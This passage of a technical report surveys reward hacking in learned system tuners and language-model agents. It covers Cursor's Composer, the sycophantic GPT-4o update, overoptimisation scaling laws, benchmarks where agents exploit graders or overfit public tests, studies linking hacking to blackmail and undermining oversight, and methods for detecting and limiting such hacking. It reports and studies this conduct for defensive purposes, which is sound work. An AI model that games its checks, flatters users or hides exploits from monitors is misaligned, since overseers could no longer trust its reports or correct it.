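A penalty for abstaining lowers the threshold. If the penalty is c, the model should abstain only when p is below (b − c)/(a + b). With Tab's values and a penalty of 0.125, the threshold falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent. If c equals b, the threshold is zero and abstaining is never the better choice. Penalising a broken tool call as heavily as a failed edit would therefore remove the incentive to send one, whatever the task, and there is no good reason for Composer to send a broken call anyway.

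The same penalty would be wrong for clarifying questions, since some of them are useful. Suppose Composer has a 20 per cent chance of success on each of two tasks. The first is an ambiguous request, where the user's answer to a question would raise the chance to 80 per cent. The second is a difficult bug, where an answer would raise it only to 22 per cent. With Tab's values, asking adds 0.6 to the expected reward from the edit in the first case and 0.02 in the second. If answering takes effort worth 0.05 to the user, Composer should ask about the ambiguous request and attempt the bug without asking. Giving every question a reward of zero treats the two cases alike, but also scoring the edit made after the answer would distinguish them.

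This arithmetic explains why Composer avoided risky edits, but not why its editing rate would have kept falling. If the edits' chances of success were spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent, Composer would stop making the quarter of them below the 25 per cent threshold, and the decline would end there. Jackson and colleagues say only that, because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses". One possible quirk is a reward that compares each edit with the average edit. The average chance of success would start at 50 per cent, so the model would learn to avoid edits below that. The average of the remaining edits would then be 75 per cent, which would become the new threshold, and the editing rate would halve each time. This explanation is an inference, and others could fit.

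### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues believe that live training gives a model more opportunities to hack its reward, because it can exploit any step from data collection to the reward formula. But they also claim that live training makes hacking "harder for the model to get away with". They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score and nothing contradicts it, while real users who need to get work done are less forgiving. Each attempted hack then serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is correct, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

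Some independent work supports learning from users. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, calls users the most faithful judges of a coding assistant and considers their feedback relatively hard to game, because it reflects whether the work was useful to them. Training on such feedback improved Qwen's results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. Cassano also says that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they do not use in production, a mismatch that live training avoids.

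Cursor's own record gives the claim less support. The team caught the clarifying questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention user complaints. Cursor's automated monitoring tools also caught two workarounds in simulated tasks, where there were no users to object. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes these tasks, in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface.

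The Qwen Team had similar success after it added a filter for badly specified tasks and monitored the agent's actions as well as its test results. Across three sets of programming tasks, the share the agent passed by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. Developers can therefore counter cheating in a simulation if they check more than the score.

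Users can even reward a hack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot on a prediction of whether a user would react to a message with a heart. The prediction had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and 28 per cent at the higher one. But optimising strongly for hearts also led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

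That habit seems to have come from how users gave hearts. They often gave them to end a conversation warmly, so a goodbye was a good predictor of a heart whether or not the rest of the answer was useful. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a 28 per cent increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, which is weak evidence about the other messages. In tests before release, both versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety, and the version with more weight on hearts lost more helpfulness. The live metric had improved, so Han and colleagues learned about the change in tone by reading the responses.

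### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A larger failure of user feedback occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, markedly sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes this reward and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

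Changing the relative weights of two rewards can make training favor flattery over honesty, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 0.3 higher on predicted thumbs-up. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on thumbs-up, the flattering answer's total is 0.10 lower. With weights of 0.5 each, it is 0.05 higher. If the weights sum to 1, the flattering answer scores higher whenever the weight on thumbs-up exceeds 0.4.

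Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. The update also generally did well in automated evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

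The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they relied partly on the same information. OpenAI's usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn approval would tend to do well on these measures, so they could not serve as a held-out metric.

Wider use exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Jackson and colleagues are partly right that real use can reveal what tests miss, but by then the update had reached users of ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week.

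The sycophancy was observed in deployment, but the evidence for the role of the thumbs-up data is OpenAI's early assessment. The company has not published a test that separates the effect of this reward from the effects of the other changes, which included updates to how ChatGPT uses its memory of past conversations. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

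Programmers may be harder to please with empty answers than people who want reassurance, because code often fails visibly. But Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The user may keep an edit, and the model may receive a good reward for it, even if the edit causes a security fault a month later. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cassano expects Cursor to need a longer training cycle then, which would delay corrections to the model.

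## Which findings from language-model training apply to system tuners

Many language models, including Composer, have hacked their rewards, and researchers have studied such models in controlled experiments that few operators could run on a live database or cooling plant. Some of the findings require only a flawed score and a search for higher scores, so they can apply to any learned tuner. Others depend on what a model has learned from text, so they can apply to a language-model tuner, which writes a system's code or chooses its settings, but not to a numeric tuner, which sets only a few numbers and has learned nothing from text. All the experiments described here ran in test environments.

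### Optimising too far against a learned score

To train a language model on human preferences, developers often first build a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The language model then learns to score well on those predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

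They compared two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the starting one. The gold score R follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

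Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, and the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence.

| Answers generated | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers, then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks when d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, it reaches its maximum of 1.36 when d is 2.72 and returns to zero when d is 7.39.

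Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better within that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Random error in the proxy makes the true gain smaller than the measured gain but, under their assumptions, does not make the gold score fall.

Random error affects any tuner that picks the best of many noisy trials. Suppose the true speeds of database configurations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. On average, only 5²/(5² + 10²), or 20 per cent, of a measured advantage is real. Configurations that measure 20 per cent faster than the mean are therefore only 4 per cent faster on average.

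The decline requires a score that becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. Some numeric tuners rely on such a score, because they use a neural network to predict results. A simple count of completed transactions stays reliable, although it can leave out things the operator wants. BCOOLER, the cooling tuner, usually picked the action with the lowest predicted energy use from up to 100,000 candidates. If the candidates were independent random draws, picking the best of 100,000 would give a KL divergence of 10.5, slightly more than in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n test. BCOOLER had two protections that their language models lacked. It penalised actions on which its ten networks disagreed, and the plant's measurements soon revealed any wrong energy prediction.

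Fresh data can also delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced points would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed constant and the distances were additive. Retraining helps with unfamiliar answers but not with random error. By the same reasoning, BCOOLER's daily retraining probably kept its predictions accurate as its behaviour changed. It could not have revealed extra energy use by the fans, because the reward did not cover that energy.

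In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger of two language models did not over-optimise more. The model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as the one with 1.2 billion. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, however, larger networks did more harm. Operators cannot draw a general rule about larger policies from either result, because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and their models had already learned from text before the experiment.

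*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A developer therefore cannot avoid over-optimisation just by leaving out the reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

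√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Raising K well above log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and increased M from 600 to 300,000. That is 500 times as much data, but log M only doubles, so the permitted divergence should only about double too. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

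A numeric tuner that searches over predictions should face a similar limit, because a few hundred real trials cannot support an unlimited search. But Aouad and colleagues derived their formula for pairwise preferences, so an operator would need new tests before using it to set a limit for a cooling plant.

### More reinforcement learning, more exploits

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models from 2024 and 2025 as agents that could run commands and edit files. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also contained shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers. A program searched the log of each run for six kinds of exploit.

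Two Claude models used no exploits on the standard tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and the same initial training on text, but afterwards learned mostly from example answers, and its rate was 0.6 per cent. The two models differ in all of their later training, so Thaman treats the gap as an association rather than proof that reinforcement learning caused it. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that relied more on reinforcement learning also had higher rates.

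The tasks closest to system tuning asked the agent to measure a program, find the slow part and speed it up. They had the highest exploit rates overall, including 15.8 per cent for R1-Zero. In one chain of reasoning, a model proposed changing the number of test iterations because this would raise the reported speed-up without making the code much faster.

One likely cause is that reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring action more likely, even if the action exploits a flaw in the scoring. This also happens in a numeric tuner, but the tuner can learn only the exploits its knobs allow. It can still overfit its settings to the test workload or make the measurement fail. Thaman's benchmark gives no credit to runs that break the grader, much as Van Aken and colleagues penalised configurations that crashed the database. The closest evidence on numeric control comes from Pan and colleagues'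 Riverraid agent, whose true score rose and then fell as training continued.

Thaman also hardened the environment by restricting access to files, checking each step, randomising intermediate results and rejecting badly formed output. The share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. Protecting the evaluation files and checking output strictly contributed most to the drop in exploits.

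Hardening should help any language-model tuner whose code runs near its evaluator. It would help much less in the hypothetical web service, whose tuner exploits an omission in the reward without tampering with the evaluator.

Thaman then made the honest solutions harder and left the shortcuts as they were. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The two Claude models went from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent, although chance could explain either increase on its own. A model that takes no shortcuts in an easy test may therefore still take them in a harder tuning job. Numeric tuners have a related problem with exploration. Jueng's agent, for example, settled for a nearby pit instead of a better goal farther away.

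### How often agents take an optional shortcut

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data instead of the evaluator. Seven language-model agents wrote programs to make predictions from synthetic tables. The agents could score their programs on a public test set as often as time allowed, while the researchers kept a second test set hidden.

In one task, many records shared a source, such as a user or device, and each source added its own fixed amount to the correct answer. An agent could estimate that amount from a source's training records and use it on the public test, which contained the same sources. The hidden test contained only new sources, so these estimates did not help there.

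Two language-model judges classed an average of 57.1 per cent of the final programs as reward hacks, with rates for individual agents ranging from 20.8 to 76.1 per cent. A rule warning against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts, included in half the runs, reduced the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and most of the improvement came from one model, GPT-5.4. Asking agents to assess whether each experiment was valid did not help either.

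These rates are much higher than Thaman's, partly because the judges used a broader definition that included ordinary optimisation towards a flawed public score as well as deliberate exploits. The 57.1 per cent is therefore not a rate of intentional cheating. However, another judge found that six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the problem in at least 88 per cent of their clearest hacks.

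The broad definition makes the result more relevant to numeric tuners, which can overfit without awareness. A database tuner that repeatedly replays the same ten minutes of traffic might choose a cache just large enough for the data in that recording. The database might then perform badly the next day, when customers request different data. A recording from another day would serve the same purpose as the hidden test set.

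The percentages do not apply to system tuners. A numeric tuner takes whatever shortcut its exploration finds and its reward favours, while a language model's choice also depends on its earlier training and its instructions. Operators can give a language-model tuner explicit prohibitions, which may work better than a general warning. In preliminary tests, Prasad and colleagues had an agent train a smaller language model. They saw no cheating in four runs with specific rules, such as a ban on training with test data, and cheating in four of five runs without them. This evidence is weak because the runs also differed in length and in the model trained.

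### From reward hacking to other misconduct

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that learning to hack a reward can lead a model to misbehave in other situations. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that had learned to hack programming tasks also cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to undermine oversight. This did not happen when the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, even though the models still hacked.

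Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about two ways to cheat, one of which was ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the hacking models cheated almost every time. The researchers then combined ten measures of misconduct into one score, including how often the model used blackmail to prevent the deployment of a system that would monitor it.

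Models that learned to hack under ordinary instructions scored from 0.25 to 0.36. Models trained with the loopholes closed scored lower, as did models told that hacking was acceptable. These comparisons suggest that hacking contributed to the misconduct, and that its effect depended on how the instructions presented it.

Jose and Stastny next tried to break the existing link before reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as a way to help developers find faults. The model expressed this view when questioned, but after it learned to hack, its misconduct score rose further, from 0.37 to 0.55. Another set of documents tried to create a new link, between hacking and particular ethical views, and a model trained on them did adopt those views after learning to hack.

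The likely explanation is that text often connects cheating with other bad conduct, so training that strengthens cheating may also strengthen whatever the model associates with it. A numeric tuner has no such associations. BCOOLER's networks, for example, could not connect a misleading temperature sensor with blackmail. A tuner can still repeat the same hack under similar conditions. For example, one that drops requests under Monday's traffic may also drop them on Tuesday.

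How far reward hacking spreads varies even among language models. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, in the models they tested, found no measurable benefit from describing hacking as acceptable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also reproduces the experiment outside Anthropic, because outsiders could not tell whether the result depended on Anthropic's own models and training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* examines a narrower spread, from familiar exploits to new ones. After training on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used new kinds in about 25 per cent of cases without being asked to look for them, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

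In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues continued the Anthropic work with a model they call Hacker-Opus. They consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind recent incidents. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, but comparing Hacker-Opus with that version alone cannot separate the effects of hacking from the other effects of training. Jose and Stastny's models without loopholes are therefore a useful control. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

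In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A tuner that can only set a few numbers has no comparable way to attack. Training a language model against a monitor can teach it to hide its exploits. *Steering RL Training* reports a related problem, in which a model learned to exploit flaws in its monitors.

A language-model tuner could show the wider spread of misconduct if reinforcement learning changes its weights. Reinforcement learning does change Composer's weights, but its broken tool calls may be too unlike deliberate cheating to have the same effect. This is an inference, and testing it would require measures of misconduct like those Jose and Stastny used.

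### Feedback loops with fixed weights

A language model can find better hacks while its weights stay the same, as Cheng and colleagues' program searches showed. Prasad and colleagues' agents worked in a similar loop, editing a program, reading its score and trying again.

One of the BaitBench tasks shows how such a loop can produce an apparent gain when no real gain is possible. Each correct answer is an independent coin flip, so no honest method can do better than 50 per cent on new data. In the smallest version, the public test has 20 answers, and a random set of guesses has a 2.1 per cent chance of getting at least 15 right. An agent that tries 100 independent sets and keeps the best has an 88 per cent chance of reporting an accuracy of 75 per cent or more. With 20,000 answers, the best of 100 sets would typically reach only 50.9 per cent.

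Agents often had an incentive to hack but did not. The judges found hacking in 16.3 per cent of runs on the coin-flip task and 82.5 per cent on the task with repeated sources. Across all three tasks, the rate fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 records to 47.9 per cent with 100,000.

Selection among noisy trials also affects numeric tuners, even if a simple search program makes the proposals. However, freezing the policy restricts a numeric tuner more than a language model. A frozen numeric policy still responds to the results of its own actions, but only in ways it acquired in training. Shaikh and colleagues' tuner, for example, reads its latest eight sets of measurements. A language model with frozen weights can use a history of scores to devise an approach it has never tried.

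Freezing the weights is therefore a weaker safeguard for a language-model tuner. But people can read the tuner's history, so an operator can find and delete an exploit among the stored programs much more easily than a strategy that training has encoded in a network's weights.

### When evaluation covers only some of what matters

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking follows from incomplete evaluation whatever the training method. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect work that their manager cannot measure. An agent divides a limited budget among several aspects of quality. Aspect i is worth wᵢ to the operator and, if the evaluation covers it, earns a reward of rᵢ. The agent behaves as if the aspect were worth

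λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the operator's goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Effort has diminishing returns, and the agent divides its budget so that a little more effort would be worth the same on every aspect of the task. Aspects that the evaluation doesn't cover lose the most weight, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

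Suppose a database divides 100 units of disk time between speed and durability, and the quality of each is the square root of its units. The operator gives each quality a weight of 1, but the evaluation rewards only speed, also with a weight of 1. An equal split has a total value of 14.14 to the operator. At λ = 0.8, the agent gives 96 units to speed and the total value falls to 11.77. At λ = 0.1, it gives speed 55 units and the loss is only about 0.1 per cent. The theorem therefore shows that some loss must occur under its assumptions, but the loss may be trivial.

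A numeric tuner optimizes only its reward, so its λ is 1, just outside the theorem's range. The tuner would allocate nothing to durability, and the value would fall to 10. Wang and Huang's other assumptions fit tuners less consistently.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a learned tuner? |
|---|---|
| Quality has at least two aspects | Yes, for example speed and durability |
| Evaluation covers only some of them | Usually |
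| The agent responds to evaluation | Yes, if training works |
| It divides a limited budget among all aspects | Only if its knobs affect the unmeasured ones |
| Each new tool creates interactions that need checking | Plausible for agents with tools, doubtful for knobs |

The budget assumption matters most, and it does not hold for OtterTune, which cannot take disk time away from durability because its developers barred it from changing the knobs that would do so. The large gains at Société Générale also did not require the sacrifice assumed in the model.

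Maximising a single overall score gives the operator the best possible result if the score adds up every aspect of quality, each weighted by its true worth. Wang and Huang argue that any single score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator, but the score's adequacy depends on whether it omits or misweights something, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports. In practice, the true weights are hard to find.

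The last assumption supports a separate claim about agents with many tools. With T tools, Wang and Huang put the number of quality aspects at no less than

T + αT(T − 1)/2,

where α is now the share of tool pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools create 55 aspects and 20 tools create 210. If engineers can afford five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91 to 48 per cent. Database knobs also interact, but one throughput measurement captures their combined effect on speed. Adding a knob reduces coverage only if it affects something that the existing measurements miss.

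Wang and Huang propose giving the same language model more tools and measuring whether unevaluated quality gets worse, but they ran no experiments. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would put effort into making itself harder to evaluate. A numeric tuner could do this only through a knob that affects measurement, such as a request timeout.

### Which findings carry over

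| Finding | Numeric tuners | Language-model tuners | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising too far lowers the true score | Applies when a learned model predicts results | Applies | Whether the same curves fit system tuning |
| More reinforcement learning brings more exploits | Applies within the limits of the knobs | Applies, though the evidence is an association | The effect of reinforcement learning alone |
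| Hardening the evaluation reduces exploits | Applies if a knob can affect measurement | Applies | How well it lasts as models improve |
| Agents take optional shortcuts | Applies as overfitting to a test workload | Applies | How often it happens in real tuning |
| Hacking spreads to other misconduct | Does not apply | Applies when training changes the weights | Whether mild hacks such as Composer's have this effect |
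| Feedback produces hacks with fixed weights | Applies only to choosing among noisy trials | Applies | How often it happens in live systems |
| Agents neglect unmeasured quality | Applies if a knob can trade it away | Applies | Whether adding tools makes it worse |

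## How operators detect and limit reward hacking in a running system

Protecting the code that computes a reward does not fix a reward that leaves out something important. Operators can also measure what the reward omits, test its terms one at a time, search for conditions in which the tuner performs badly, override the tuner while it runs, or discount rewards that look unreliable. A method that relies only on the measurements already in the reward will miss the same problems the reward misses.

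### A search engine that earned more by getting worse

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, because people searched again when the first results were useless and clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary links were bad. No learning system was involved, but a tuner rewarded for either metric could have learned to make the results worse.

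To choose a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user, roughly the number of visits each person makes, as the main measure of success because satisfied people come back more often. The number of users can't show success because the experiment's design fixes it, and queries per session may rise because people are struggling.

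Suppose a user normally makes ten visits a month with two queries each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug raises queries per visit to 2.4, and the user makes 9.5 visits in the first month. Queries rise by 14 per cent to 22.8, while visits fall by 5 per cent. If visits later fall to eight a month, the user makes only 19.2 queries. A one-month test judged on queries would make the bug look like an improvement, while measuring visits per user would show the harm in the first month.

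Sessions per user can serve as a held-back metric for a tuner rewarded for queries or revenue. To interpret it, the operator needs a comparison group of users, machines or days that stay on the old settings. Keeping this group for months helps catch slow losses. If a coding assistant's editing rate falls slightly with each release, comparing each version with the last might not reveal the decline, but a group kept on the original version would show all of it.

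Running a comparison for longer does not always make it more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that longer experiments hardly narrowed the uncertainty in sessions per user, because the differences between users grew along with the amount of data. To get a more precise result, an operator may therefore need to include more users rather than run the comparison for more weeks.

The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the tuner. Suppose a tuned sender takes 8 Mbit/s of a 10 Mbit/s link and leaves 2 for a sender in the comparison group. Tuning then appears to make downloads four times as fast. If the operator tunes both senders, they may get 5 each, the same as before any tuning. The operator could avoid this error by comparing whole links, or by alternating tuned and untuned days, as Luo and colleagues did at the cooling plants.

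A held-back metric loses some independence each time the operator uses it to choose between versions. An operator who tries 50 reward formulas and keeps the one with the most sessions per user is optimising that metric, even though the tuner never receives it as reward. A second metric that plays no part in the choice would be a cleaner check.

### Taking the reward apart and writing it down

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) discusses reward ablation, in which engineers remove one term from the reward and observe how the learned behaviour changes. This can show whether one metric has too much influence. Lin and colleagues' kernel experiment used this kind of ablation and showed how much the learned behaviour depended on the validity reward.

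Ablation can test only the terms in the reward. In the invented web service, removing the charge for servers would make six, eight and ten servers score the same, so the tuner would no longer be rewarded for cutting servers. This would show the engineers that the charge drives the cuts, but they would also have to count requests to learn that the cuts lose some. Gilbert and colleagues add that trial-and-error ablation may leave several workable rewards that reflect different views of the designer's role.

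They therefore propose a Reward Report, a document that engineers write before deployment and update afterwards. It has six parts:

- basic details of the system and who is responsible for it;
- the goal, the performance metrics, the separate oversight metrics and the known ways the system can fail;
- the people and agencies it affects, and how they can seek redress;
- the reward, the algorithm, the measurements and their limitations;
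- the tests and the standards the system must meet;
- a schedule for reviews, the events that trigger an update, and a log of changes.

The report should also record the metrics the designers considered and rejected, and how far ahead the learner plans. Gilbert and colleagues want the report to include detailed measurements of behaviour that the reward does not cover. For a database tuner, it would state whether the tuner can change durability settings, which several recent papers leave unclear. For Composer, it would state whether kept edits count towards the reward.

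Reward Reports are a proposal, and the white paper gives no evidence that they reduce reward hacking. Writing down the oversight metrics could help engineers notice an omission, but a report covers only what its writers think to include. The bank's database tuner and Cursor's models change at very different speeds. A report reviewed every six months might suit the tuner, but Cursor could release hundreds of versions of Composer in that time, so its report would have to be updated when measured behaviour changes.

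### Searching for conditions in which a controller does badly

Average results can hide rare failures, so two groups built programs that search for them. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, present ReGuard, which looks for conditions where a learned controller does badly but another controller does well. For a set of conditions e, it measures the learned controller's regret:

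regret(e) = reward of the best available alternative − reward of the learned controller.

Low reward alone would be a poor target, because every controller does badly when the network fails. Regret excludes such cases.

Hè and colleagues tested Pensieve, the video player; Sage, a congestion controller that learned from records of hand-designed ones; and a controller they call Park, which assigns jobs to fast and slow servers. To test Sage, they used reinforcement learning to train a search program that changed the network conditions step by step. Sage and three hand-designed controllers each ran in a separate emulated network with identical changes, and the program earned more reward the further Sage fell behind the best of the three.

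Sage's average shortfall was 1.7 per cent on normal traffic, 40.7 per cent under conditions found by random search, and 63.8 per cent under those found by ReGuard. In one case, with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94 per cent below that of BBR, a hand-designed controller. Park's shortfall rose from 0.3 to 43.5 per cent. In one workload, Park sent 97.3 per cent of small jobs to slow servers, while a simple rule sent 81.1 per cent of them to idle fast servers.

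These shortfalls are lower bounds on the worst case within the conditions searched, because the search may have missed worse conditions and an ideal controller might do better than the alternatives compared.

In the CCLab study, Chen and colleagues trained an adversary to vary the bandwidth of an emulated link between 1 and 96 Mbit/s. With no other limit, the adversary jumped between the two extremes, which would defeat almost any controller. They therefore limited how sharply the bandwidth could change on average over a short window, and compared the adversary's results with those of random changes under the same limit.

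| Controller | Design | Bandwidth used, random changes | Bandwidth used, worst pattern found | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Learned | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 |
| Orca | Learned | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 |
| TCP Vegas | Hand-designed | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 |
| TCP Illinois | Hand-designed | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 |
| CUBIC | Hand-designed | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 |
| TCP LP | Hand-designed | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 |

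The learned controllers lost less, apparently because they followed changes in bandwidth more quickly. This does not contradict the results for Sage, because ReGuard looks for conditions that suit one of the hand-designed rules but not the learned controller, whereas Chen and colleagues looked for conditions that hurt each controller by itself.

The CCLab results also show that a search can miss the worst case. For four of the six controllers, including Orca, the most damaging pattern came from a search against a different controller.

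Chen and colleagues then retrained Orca with these patterns making up a fifth of its training. Orca's use of the bandwidth rose from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent on the pattern designed against it, but its average queuing delay on a standard set of simulated links also rose, from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

### Why the search cannot find a missing cost

Both searches look for conditions in which a controller scores badly, so they tend to miss reward hacking, which produces a good score. Suppose that, in the invented web service, ReGuard compares a tuner that runs six servers with a trusted rule that runs ten.

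| Measure | Trusted rule, ten servers | Tuner, six servers | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| Value to the operator | −10 | −21 | 11 |

The tuner scores better than the trusted rule on the proxy, so the regret is negative and the search moves on to other conditions, even though this case is a serious failure by the operator's own measure. More computing time would not help, because the search would only get better at finding low proxy scores.

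These searches therefore mostly find failures caused by bad learning or distribution shift. Sage's collapse on a lossy link and Park's use of slow servers were not reward hacking, because each lowered the agent's own reward.

The ReGuard tests of Sage have this kind of gap. They score throughput, delay and packet loss but not fairness between flows, which Hè and colleagues leave to future work. Each controller ran in its own emulated network, so the search could not have found a case in which Sage starved another sender.

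Operators can fix the search by scoring it with a held-back metric. For the web service, the search could look for traffic in which the tuner drops many more requests than the trusted rule does. For congestion control, it could look for links on which a competing CUBIC flow slows down most. Chen and colleagues note that changing the adversary's reward would let their program target fairness.

The adversary's reward must be designed carefully even when it includes every relevant measure. Chen and colleagues first rewarded their adversary with the negative of Orca's reward, which combines throughput, loss and delay. In a test that distorted the controllers' delay measurements, the adversary mainly increased delay for Orca and Canopy. It reduced throughput for BBR and Vegas, but their delay also fell, so it was unclear whether they performed worse overall. The researchers then changed the reward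 so that the adversary had to reduce throughput without also reducing delay.

### Overriding the tuner while it runs

A fallback controller is a simple, trusted rule that takes over when a learned policy looks unsafe, as the plant's existing controller did for BCOOLER, the cooling tuner. False alarms reduce the tuner's benefit. Suppose a tuner saves 9 per cent of a plant's energy, but a false alarm turns it off once a week and staff take a day to restart it. The tuner then runs six days in seven, and the saving falls to about 7.7 per cent. Automatic restarts would recover most of that, but they might also return control to a faulty policy before anyone examined it. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms but let real failures last longer.

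ReGuard intervenes more narrowly. It compares the learned controller's decisions with those of the alternative that did better, and turns the differences into rules based on the controller's current measurements. These rules make the controller slightly more or less aggressive, or exclude some choices. If no rule applies, the controller's decision stands. For Park, one rule flags a small job that arrives when a slow server has a backlog and a fast one has spare capacity. Other rules then determine which servers Park may use.

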